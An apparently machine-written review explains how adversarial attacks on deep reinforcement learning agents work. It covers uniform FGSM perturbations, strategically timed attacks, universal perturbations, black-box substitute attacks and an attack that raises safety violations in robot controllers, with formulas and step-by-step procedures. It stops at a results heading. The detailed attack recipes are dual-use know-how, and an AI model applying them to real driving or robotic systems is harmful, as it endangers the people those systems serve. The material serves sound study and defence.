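# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents: uniform, strategically timed, Q-value and multi-objective attacks

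## What an attack on a reinforcement learning agent changes, and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training shifts its behaviour towards actions that earn more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. These agents have learned to play Atari games and Go, and researchers have applied them to driving, robotics, power grids and air traffic control.

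A small change to a neural network's input can be computed to produce a very different output, and reinforcement learning agents that use neural networks inherit this weakness. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, date the first reports of such attacks on deep reinforcement learning to early 2017. An adversarial attack changes what an agent observes, the rewards it learns from or how its environment responds, in order to make it act badly. The agent under attack is the victim, and the person or program that makes the change is the attacker.

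Most of the research concerns attacks that change the agent's observations. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) tests four such attacks in a study of detection: the uniform, strategically timed, Q-value and multi-objective attacks. They differ mainly in how the attacker decides when to interfere.

### States, actions and values

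Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for that move. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

In many tasks the agent receives a camera image or a row of sensor readings instead of the state itself. The model then also needs an observation function, which links states to observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses this extended model. In it, attacks on observations are a separate category because they change only the observation function.

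A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The difference between the Q-values of the best action and another action in the same state is therefore how much expected return the agent loses by taking the other action once.

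In a simple example, a robot crosses a building in two moves, first through an open hall and then over the landing at the top of a staircase. At each place it can go straight or veer. In the hall, going straight earns 0, while veering scrapes the robot against a wall and earns −1. Both moves take it to the landing. There, going straight reaches the goal and earns 10, while veering sends the robot down the stairs and earns −10. Either way, the episode ends.

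A well-trained robot goes straight both times, so with γ = 1 both V(hall) and V(landing) are 10. On the landing, Q(straight) is 10 and Q(veer) is −10, a gap of 20. In the hall, Q(straight) is 0 + 10 = 10 and Q(veer) is −1 + 10 = 9, a gap of 1. An attacker who can force the wrong action has four options:

| Where the attacker forces a wrong action | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 0 |
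| Hall only | 9 | 1 |
| Landing only | −10 | 20 |
| Hall and landing | −11 | 21 |

Attacking only on the landing does 20/21 of the damage, about 95%, with half the interventions. The difference between the hall and the landing comes entirely from the state in which the mistake happens, not from the perturbation.

### Where an attacker can reach in

According to Behzadan and Munir, an attacker can target an agent's environment, its sensors, its reward signal, the memory of past experience from which some agents learn, and the actuators that carry out its actions. Their running example is a self-driving car. An attacker could blind its cameras with lasers or rearrange obstacles on the road. If the car's reward depends on its GPS distance from its destination, false GPS signals would corrupt the reward and teach the car to navigate wrongly.

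For most purposes four attack points are enough:

| Attack point | What the attacker changes | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The image or reading that the victim receives | Possible | Possible, and the most common subject of study |
| Action | The command on its way from the victim to the environment | Possible | Possible |
| Reward | The number from which the victim learns | Possible | No effect on a victim that has stopped learning |
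| Dynamics | How the environment responds, for example friction or the movement of other cars | Possible | Possible |

A trained policy turns observations into actions and no longer uses rewards, as Schott and colleagues point out, so reward attacks work after deployment only if the agent is still learning. Attacks on actions and attacks on dynamics overlap. If the victim chooses one steering angle and the attacker alters the command so that the wheels turn at another, the same decision has a different result. Schott and colleagues therefore count action attacks as one way of changing the dynamics.

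*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, classifies attacks somewhat differently, by whether they target the state space, the action space, the reward function or the model. Attacks on the model alter the network's weights or structure, or copy the policy by watching what the agent does. Of the 24 papers in the survey's comparison table, 14 target the state space. However, that class includes both attacks on observations and attacks on the environment, which affect the victim very differently.

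These attacks also require different kinds of access. An attacker can move an obstacle without access to the car's software, but needs access to the system to alter a camera image between the lens and the network. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes attacks on dynamics as potentially the more realistic risk of the attacks it compares. Attacks during training need access at an early stage, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an attacker will not always have this.

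### The real environment and the perceived one

An observation attack leaves the environment alone. To keep the notation light, suppose that the victim would normally observe the true state s. One step under attack then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, so that the victim receives s + δ.
3. The victim chooses an action a by applying its policy to s + δ.
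4. The environment moves to s′ according to T(s, a, s′), using the true state s, and pays the reward.
5. The attacker may perturb s′ before the victim receives it.

The victim's record of events no longer matches what happened. Suppose the robot goes straight from the hall to the landing, but the attacker makes the landing look like another stretch of hall. The robot then records a move from the hall to the hall, which the real building does not allow. Majadas and colleagues describe this as a switch between two decision processes. The real one is M, with transition function T and reward function R. The perceived one is M_δ, which has the same states and actions but uses T_δ and R_δ instead of T and R.

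The same attack can also be described from outside the victim. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write h(s) for the observation that the attacker substitutes in state s, and define a new policy π_h(a|s) = π(a|h(s)). To an observer who knows the true state, the environment is unchanged and the victim has begun to follow a worse policy. Both descriptions are correct. The outside description is useful for calculating damage, because the return depends on real states and real actions. A monitor that shares the victim's sensors has access only to the perceived transitions, so the victim's description suits detection.

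Schott and colleagues explain that a perturbation to an observation has no influence on the rest of the episode unless it changes the victim's action, while a change to the dynamics at one step affects everything after it. A perturbation that fails to change the action may still leave an odd transition in the record, so the attacker risks discovery for no gain. When a perturbation does change the action, the victim reaches a different state and must continue from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding of effects along a trajectory as the main difference from supervised learning, where a network labels each input separately.

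### When to perturb

Every observation attack combines two decisions: at which steps to perturb, and which perturbation to add. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated these as separate problems and wrote both into one formula. In an episode of L steps, the victim receives

s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, with bₜ equal to 0 or 1.

The switches b₁ to b_L form the attack schedule, and the δₜ are the perturbations. The attacker tries to minimize the victim's expected return while keeping the sum of the switches at or below Γ, the maximum number of interventions.

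Each of the L switches has two settings, so there are 2^L schedules. The robot's two-move episode has four, which fit in a small table. An episode of 100 steps has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and limiting the attacker to exactly five strikes still leaves about 75 million. The attacker also can't score each step once and add up the results, because a strike at step 10 changes which states the victim meets from step 11 onward. Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb instead of solving the problem exactly.

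Their example is the video game Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A small perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, changed the agent's move from up to down, and the paddle missed. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the reward. The example of the hall and the landing shows the same situation with numbers.

Attacking at every step does not always do the most harm. Qiaoben and colleagues constructed a small grid world with one cell worth +1, one worth −1 and the rest worth nothing. The best route, which leads to the +1 cell, and the worst route, which leads to the −1 cell, both pass through a common cell and leave it by the same move. An attacker who disturbs the victim's preferred action in every cell also disturbs that shared move, which makes the victim less likely to reach the −1 cell. This limitation applies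 to untargeted attacks, which push the victim off its preferred action without choosing a replacement. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the victim's action and could leave the shared move in place.

### Which perturbation to add

The second decision builds on research into image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives a different output. Attackers commonly find one by looking for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the output, so that f(x + δ) differs from f(x), or by fixing a maximum perturbation size ε, called the perturbation budget, and looking for the δ within it that maximizes the loss, a measure of harm. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the second approach, changing every input feature by ε in a single step.

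An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label. An agent's observations have no correct labels, and as Lin and colleagues observe, the success of an attack on an agent depends on how much it reduces the agent's reward. This makes the attacker's loss harder to choose. Many attackers treat the agent's preferred action as the correct label and push the network away from it, but the agent may then take an action that is nearly as good.

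"Largest perturbation allowed" only has a meaning once there is a way to measure size. A norm does this by turning a list of changes into one number, and three norms are common:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, such as one pixel or one sensor reading.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: square the changes, add them up and take the square root.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

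Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm used to measure them. In an observation of four numbers, a perturbation that moves each number by 0.1 has an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 0.2 and an l1 norm of 0.4. A perturbation that moves only one number, by 0.2, has a norm of 0.2 under all three. The two are equally large in l2, but the second is twice as large as the first in l-infinity and half as large in l1. The norms can differ more when an observation has more features. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a change of 0.01 to every pixel has an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of 1 and an l1 norm of 100.

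An ε is nearly meaningless without its norm, and current work uses different norms. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits the l2 norm. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks and defences, uses l-infinity for agents that pick from a list of actions and l2 for agents whose actions are continuous quantities such as engine thrust.

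### What the attacker pays

An attack's cost includes both the perturbation size and the attack rate, which is the share of an episode's steps at which the attacker intervenes. Behzadan and Munir include both in the attacker's budget by limiting how many pixels the attacker may change in a frame and how often it may change a frame. In the robot example, an attack on the landing alone has a rate of 50%.

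Computation is harder to compare because attackers do it at different times. An attacker who computes each perturbation from scratch must finish before the victim receives its next observation. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per perturbed step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up the perturbation in small moves, needs ten in the default setting that Mohan et al. use. He et al. instead train a network in advance to produce perturbations. Each perturbation then takes a single pass through that network, so the attack itself needs little computation, but the attacker must first collect data and train the network.

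Attacks also differ in how much knowledge of the victim they require. A white-box attacker has access to the victim's network and its parameters, and so can calculate directly how each input feature affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access, and usually trains a substitute agent on the same task, computes perturbations against the substitute and applies them to the victim, hoping they will work on both. This often succeeds. In their 2017 experiments on agents trained with DQN, a method that learns Q-values with a neural network, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of perturbations carried over.

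An attack described as "black-box" can still rely on a good deal of access. The attacker in those experiments trained the substitute in the victim's own environment and knew the victim's reward function. The black-box attacker in the work of He and colleagues may likewise interact with a clean copy of the environment. Copying the victim by imitation avoids the need for that environment but requires recordings of the victim's observations and actions, or the chance to query it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticizes existing attacks on finished agents for typically assuming broad knowledge that an attacker often lacks once the agent is in service. Black-box results are therefore best read alongside what the attacker could observe, query or rehearse on.

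### Who might notice

Wu and colleagues write that any attack must be both stealthy and effective. Stealth depends on the observer. When a person is looking at images, researchers usually treat a small perturbation norm as sufficient for stealth, and He and colleagues set their l2 limit for this reason. But a norm is a rough substitute for human perception. A faint change spread over a textured image can have the same l2 norm as a bright dot in an empty sky, though only the dot is easy to spot. A victim that reads eight numbers from its sensors may have no human observer.

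A statistical detector looks for other signs, such as observations that are rare in normal operation or transitions that do not fit the environment. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked steps that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean steps that it flags. Even a 1% false positive rate produces about five false alarms in a clean run of 500 steps. Many trained agents also keep some randomness in their choices, and Behzadan and Munir note that this makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary odd action.

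A low attack rate gives either kind of observer fewer chances to notice the attack, but it does not make any single perturbation harder to see. Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid perturbing every step because they wanted to reduce those chances.

### How much harm the attack does

The most direct measure of an attack's effect is the return lost, meaning the victim's usual return minus its return under attack. Researchers also count how often the perturbation changed the victim's action, which shows whether the perturbations work but not how much return is lost. In the robot example, one changed action lowers the return by either 1 or 20. If the attacker wants the victim to reach a particular place, the relevant measure is how often the victim arrives there.

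The mean return can stay high even when a few episodes go very badly. Suppose an attack sends the robot down the stairs in 5 episodes out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. The mean return falls only from 10 to 9, while the mean over the worst 5% of episodes falls from 10 to −10. This second mean is called the conditional value at risk. Mohan and colleagues include it in their library, along with the mean return, the return in the worst episodes and the rate at which episodes end early.

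For their main results they use a measure that covers several budgets at once. They plot the return against ε, take the area under the curve and divide it by the area for the same agent without an attack. A score of 1 means no loss. With budgets up to 0.05 and no defence in place, the agents for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, scored as follows:

| Victim's training method | FGSM | PGD |
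|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| SAC (continuous actions) | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 |

FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN agent but far less to the SAC agent, so neither method is stronger against every agent. The attacks appeared to improve the PPO agent's scores. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the agent having learned the task so poorly that small perturbations sometimes acted as useful noise. In a simulated motorway task, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack they tried.

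Results like these make it risky to quote an attack's effect without naming the victim, its unattacked return and the task. They also limit what one can learn from comparing published figures. Mohan and colleagues found that most studies still use their own code, budgets and measures, so a difference between two reported losses may reflect the test conditions as much as the attacks.

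## The uniform attack, which perturbs every observation

The simplest schedule is to attack at every step, so every switch bₜ equals 1 and the attacker only has to decide which perturbation to add. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use adversarial examples against fully trained reinforcement learning agents. The agents were no longer learning, and the attacker could change only the images they received. In the same year, Lin and colleagues named this tactic of attacking at every step the uniform attack. "Uniform" describes only the schedule, since the attacker computes a new perturbation for each observation.

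### From a linear model to the fast gradient sign method

Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations with FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had developed for image classifiers. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of n input features by a weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation δ changes the output by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight. The best perturbation is therefore

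δ = ε sign(w),

and it raises the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

The effect grows with the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays at ε. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all weights have the same size and the attacker picks each sign at random, the typical effect is εm√n. The Atari agents in these experiments received 28,224 features at a time, so in a linear model of that size the aligned perturbation would have 168 times the typical effect of random signs.

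A neural network is not linear, but the attacker can approximate its loss J near the current observation by a linear function. The weights of that function are the gradient, ∇ₛJ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. Putting the gradient in place of w gives FGSM:

δ = ε sign(∇ₛJ)

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

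It is less clear why FGSM works so well on deep networks. Huang and colleagues point out that these networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions of their input. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. So FGSM may work for reasons that are not part of its derivation.

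### Why a DQN needs a softmax

FGSM perturbs an input to increase a loss. Huang and colleagues treated the victim's preferred action, a*, as the correct label and used the loss J = −log π(a*|s), which rises as the victim becomes less likely to choose a*.

The training methods TRPO and A3C produce policies that give each action a probability, so the attacker can calculate the gradient directly. A DQN produces Q-values and always takes the action with the highest one. Written as probabilities, its policy gives that action 1 and every other action 0. A very small change to the observation shifts the Q-values slightly but almost never changes which action has the highest one. The probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same, and the gradient is zero for almost every observation.

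The solution is to pass the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that change smoothly:

p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If a perturbation lowers the first Q-value to 1.99, its probability falls to 0.729 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.316. The attacker can use this change in loss to choose the direction of the perturbation. Only the attacker uses the softmax, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

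### One ε under three norms

Huang and colleagues also derived versions of FGSM for the l2 and l1 norms. They set each limit to the norm of a perturbation that changes all d features by ε, which is ε√d for l2 and εd for l1.

The table shows all three versions applied to a linear model with weights (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, −0.2) and ε = 0.1, assuming that the perturbation keeps every feature within its allowed range.

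| Norm | Limit | Best perturbation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.18 |
| l2 | 0.2 | (0.16, −0.08, 0.08, −0.04) | 0.20 |
| l1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |

The l-infinity attack changes every feature by the same amount. The l2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the l1 attack uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. Because real pixel values are bounded, the l1 attack pushes the most influential feature to the end of its range, then the next, until the budget runs out.

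This way of matching the limits favours the l1 attacker. Any perturbation within the l-infinity limit is also within the l2 limit, and any within the l2 limit is also within the l1 limit. At equal ε, the l1 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the other two, and many more.

For the Atari agents, an observation is the last four frames of the game in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. That makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 features. With ε = 0.001, the l-infinity attacker can change each feature by up to a thousandth of its range, and the l2 attacker has a budget of 0.168. The l1 attacker has a budget of 28.2, enough to move about 28 features across their full range, for example by turning seven pixels from black to white in all four frames.

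### What the attack did to Atari agents

The experiments used the games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, Huang and colleagues trained five agents with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO adjusts a policy directly while limiting how much each update can change it, and A3C trains a policy and a value function together, using many copies of the agent in parallel. The researchers kept only agents that scored within 80% of the maximum, and no more than three for each game and method. Each reported return is undiscounted and averaged over ten episodes.

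All three types of agent were vulnerable in all four games. In many cases, an l-infinity perturbation of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. At equal ε, the l1 attacks did the most harm, which is unsurprising given how the limits were matched. In one Pong example, the l1 attacker drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to l-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is modest evidence about the training methods themselves, because each combination had at most three agents and some had only one. The difference also matters less at larger budgets. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents on three Atari games. At ε = 0.01, FGSM and the other attacks they compared destroyed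 the performance of every agent except a PPO agent playing Freeway.

### Changes that an 8-bit image cannot hold

Many digital images are 8-bit, which means they store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of that distance, so rounding to the nearest level removes it. Huang and colleagues noted that their perturbed images were indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8-bit form.

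They meant this to show how subtle the attack is, but it also restricts who could carry it out. The attacker must change the pixel values after the system digitises the image and before the network reads them, at a point where the software stores them with finer than 8-bit precision. Someone who can only alter the scene or edit an 8-bit video stream would need a larger perturbation. At ε = 0.01, the change is about two and a half brightness levels, so it would survive rounding. The l1 attack would also survive because it changes a few pixels by large amounts, but a person might see it.

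### Attacking an agent without access to its network

Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attacks through a substitute agent. The attacker always had access to the victim's training environment. In the easier case, the attacker also knew the victim's training method, settings and network architecture, but not the random starting weights. In the harder case, the attacker knew neither the training method nor its settings and used a substitute trained by a different method.

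The attack did less harm when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed on the victim worked best, followed by those from an agent trained with the same method and then those from an agent trained with a different one. Even the last group cut returns significantly in most games, especially at larger ε. With the l1 norm, switching to a different training method barely weakened the attack in most cases. One possible reason is that a false ball in the image would mislead any agent that tracks the ball, although the experiments did not test this.

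Later results suggest that this order tends to hold but has exceptions. He and colleagues found that FGSM lost much of its effect on unseen victims in simulated robot control, especially in the Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker tasks. They attribute the loss partly to perturbations that fit the substitute agent too closely. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the reverse at ε = 0.005 in HalfCheetah, another simulated robot task. Perturbations from a substitute reduced the return from 8,257 to 2,150, while those computed on the victim's own network reduced it only to 3,448. At ε = 0.01, the two attacks were almost equally effective.

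### Objections to striking at every step

Lin and colleagues called the uniform attack preliminary and objected that it treats each observation separately, although an agent's observations form a connected sequence. Many tasks give rewards only occasionally, so many of the perturbations make no difference but still risk detection. Their own attack did as much damage on average as the uniform attack while perturbing about 25% of the steps.

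The wasted effort matters little when each perturbation takes little computation, as with FGSM. Tekgul and Marchal identified a more serious practical problem. An Atari agent's observation combines several frames, and FGSM computes a perturbation for all of them once the last has arrived. By then, the agent may have stored the earlier frames in its memory, so the attacker would have to rewrite them. An attacker with that much control could simply replace the stored images and would not need adversarial perturbations.

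### Reusing one perturbation for the rest of the episode

The similarity between consecutive observations can also help the attacker, because a perturbation that works on one frame may work on the next. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that uses this similarity. The attacker collects the first k frames of an episode, averages their gradients, computes a single perturbation from the average and adds it to every later frame. This still changes almost every observation, but the attacker computes the perturbation only once.

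In TORCS, a driving simulator, a DQN agent earned the following returns over 500 frames with an l-infinity limit of 0.05:

| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 571.4 |
| New FGSM perturbation for every frame | 5.8 |
| One perturbation computed from the first 10 frames | 8.6 |
| One perturbation computed from the first 60 frames | 22.6 |
| One random perturbation, added after 10 frames | 581.7 |

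Reuse helps most when the attacker cannot see inside the network and must estimate the gradient from its outputs. The attacker can do this by raising and lowering each pixel in turn and recording how the output changes, which takes 14,112 queries for one 84 by 84 pixel image. The researchers reduced this to about 5,900 by testing pixels at random and then concentrating on the neighbours of those with a large effect. They also used only the 12 frames, out of the first 60, in which the victim's Q-values varied most between actions. The attack still reduced the return to 28.7 with about 71,000 queries in total, compared with about 7 million for a full estimate on each of 500 frames.

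The shortcuts sometimes weaken the attack. In HalfCheetah, the same combination of shortcuts had no effect at ε = 0.005, while FGSM on every frame cut the return by more than half. At ε = 0.01, the combination reduced the return from 8,257 to 1,498. In the racing game Enduro, it reduced the return from 43 to 27 at the smaller budget, while FGSM reduced it to 2.

The researchers also adapted the method to a printed image, so an attacker does not need access to the digitised data. They placed the print in view of a small Anki Vector robot that steered by camera, and tested it from 50 viewing angles. With the print directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded 55% of the time when they used the victim's network to design it and 50% when they only queried the network. Moving the print to the left lowered these rates to 33% and 29%.

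### Universal perturbations computed in advance

Computing a perturbation during the episode takes time, even if the attacker does it only once. Tekgul and Marchal found that the white-box version of the reuse attack needed 5.3 to 7.2 seconds on Pong. The game shows 60 frames a second, or one about every 16 milliseconds, so the attacker must either freeze the game or let an average of 102 states pass before the perturbation is ready.

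Their alternative is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes before the episode and can add to any observation. For a DQN agent, the method works as follows:

1. The attacker records one episode and copies the victim's network.
2. The attacker keeps only the states in which the softmax of the Q-values varies at least as much between actions as it does on average, because the choice of action matters more there.
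3. Starting from a perturbation of zero, the attacker goes through these states. If the current perturbation does not yet change the victim's action, the attacker finds the smallest addition that does, adds it and cuts the total back to the limit ε.
4. The attacker repeats the process until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the recorded states, or stops after a fixed number of rounds.

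Tekgul and Marchal tested two versions. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each frame in the observation, while UAP-O adds the same pattern to all of them. For a DQN agent playing Pong, the times were:

| Attack | Preparation before the episode | Time needed during play |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 1.3 milliseconds per observation |
| Reuse within the episode | None | 5.3 seconds, once |
| UAP-S | 36.4 seconds | 0.027 milliseconds per observation |
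| UAP-O | 138.3 seconds | 0.027 milliseconds per observation |

FGSM already runs within the 16 milliseconds available, so for Atari games the roughly fiftyfold gain in speed matters less than the attacker's ability to perturb each frame as it arrives. The victim then stores the altered frame, so the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the victim's memory.

FGSM remained the most effective attack on the Atari agents, with UAP-S second in almost every test. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every case once ε reached 0.004, while random noise of the same size had little effect. The universal perturbations changed the image less overall than FGSM at the same ε, which probably makes them harder to see.

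On two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, the attacks needed an ε of about 0.2 to be effective. These agents have no Q-values for the attacker to use, so Tekgul and Marchal looked for perturbations that lowered the victim's estimate of V(s). The victim may still choose the same action when this estimate falls.

Universal perturbations can also outperform attacks that treat each frame separately. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that combines past images into a running internal state and acts on it. On a simulated walking task with an l-infinity limit of 24/255, or about 0.094, an attack designed to change the victim's action as much as possible at each frame lowered the return by only 1.84%, while a universal perturbation lowered it by 23.25%. Wang and colleagues argue that the internal state smooths out disturbances that vary from frame to frame,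 whereas a constant disturbance keeps pushing it in the same direction.

The paper's own attack lies between the two approaches. Before the episode, the attacker computes many perturbations that lower the victim's value estimate and extracts 32 patterns that summarize them. During play, the attacker searches only for mixtures of these patterns and changes the mixture gradually. The attack lowered the return by 26.07%, slightly more than the universal perturbation did.

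### An attack based on recorded demonstrations

The universal attacks of Tekgul and Marchal require a copy of the victim's network. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, developed an attack that needs neither a copy nor queries to the victim. They attack agents trained with safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The cost might be the number of steps on which a car exceeds a speed limit. The attacker wants to raise this cost but does not know how the victim's designers defined it.

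The attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour from the victim. It also needs an environment with the same task and rewards to train a substitute agent. A second network learns to give low scores to observations from the recordings and high scores to observations from the substitute. It takes turns training with the substitute, which learns to avoid high scores. The final scoring network is a rough guide to what is unsafe. A third network learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

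During the attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation that would make the substitute choose an action leading to a high-scoring observation. The search takes 25 small gradient steps and is repeated at every control step, so this is still a uniform attack. The attack relies on the victim reacting to the perturbation much as the substitute does.

Fan and colleagues tested it on four simulated car and drone tasks and on the driving simulator MetaDrive. At the largest budget they report for each task, the average safety cost per episode rose as follows:

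| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 11.93 |

In the car and drone tasks, an episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so a victim with a cost of 256 broke a safety rule on most steps. In MetaDrive, the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so lost return alone would not have shown most of the harm.

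The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. The exceptions were the smallest budget in CarRun and the two smaller budgets in DroneRun. The attack also worked with recordings of a different agent trained on the same task. When Fan and colleagues used these, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise. The attacker changed the encoded observation inside the robot's perception software rather than the camera's input. With the recordings, the attacker did not need access to the victim's network, but still had to tamper with the data on its way there.

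## The strategically timed attack, which strikes when one action matters

Lin and colleagues proposed the strategically timed attack as a less conspicuous alternative to the uniform attack. The attacker runs the victim's network on each observation, checks how strongly the victim prefers one action over another, and perturbs the observation only if the preference is strong. They also introduced an "enchanting attack", which lures the victim to a chosen state.

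### Why the attacker cannot compute the best schedule

Ideally, the attacker would choose all the switches b₁ to b_L and all the perturbations of an episode together, to minimize the victim's expected return with at most Γ strikes. This is a mixed-integer programme, because the switches are whole numbers and the perturbations vary continuously. In an Atari episode of 100 steps, the attacker would have to choose 100 switches and about 2.8 million pixel changes.

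The problem is large, and the attacker would need to know how the environment responds to each wrong action to score even a single schedule. Lin and colleagues therefore used rules of thumb based only on the current step to decide when and how to attack.

### The preference function c(s)

Their rule for timing compares the victim's most and least preferred actions. For an agent such as A3C, whose network gives each action a probability, the preference function is

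c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. The attacker strikes, setting bₜ = 1, whenever c(sₜ) is at least β, a threshold fixed in advance.

The reasoning is that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when all actions are about equally good, which makes c(s) close to 0. If the agent puts nearly all its probability on one action, that action is presumably necessary, and c(s) is close to 1.

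For a DQN agent, the attacker divides each Q-value by a constant T, the temperature, and then turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, as in the uniform attack, which skips the division. The preference c(s) is the largest of these probabilities minus the smallest. The higher the temperature, the closer together the probabilities are. Lin and colleagues set T to 1 in all their experiments.

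In the paper's Pong example, c(s) is below the threshold β at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, and reaches it at step 84, when the ball is close. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent's probabilities for up, stay and down are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at step 25, and 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 at step 84. Then c(s) is 0.03 at step 25 and 0.88 at step 84, so the attacker strikes at step 84 but not at step 25.

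### Pushing the victim towards its least preferred action

The timed attack is targeted because the attacker tries to make the victim take a specific action, the one it originally ranked lowest. This fits the timing rule, since c(s) compares that action with the one the victim ranked highest.

To find the perturbation, Lin and colleagues used a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had developed for image classifiers. It tries to keep the perturbation small while raising the network's score for the target action above its scores for all other actions. The search takes many small steps, each needing a gradient calculation, so it requires far more computation than FGSM. Lin and colleagues chose it because it could break several defences that worked against simpler methods.

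They stopped the search once the perturbation's l-infinity norm fell below 0.007, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That threshold is seven times the 0.001 with which Huang and colleagues halved many agents' returns. It is also a little under two brightness levels of an 8-bit image, so a change of that size would survive rounding.

Timing the attack saves computation. The attacker must still run the victim's network once per step to calculate c(s), but runs the compute-intensive search only at the steps it attacks. Schott and colleagues make the same point about sparse attacks in general.

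### Results in five Atari games

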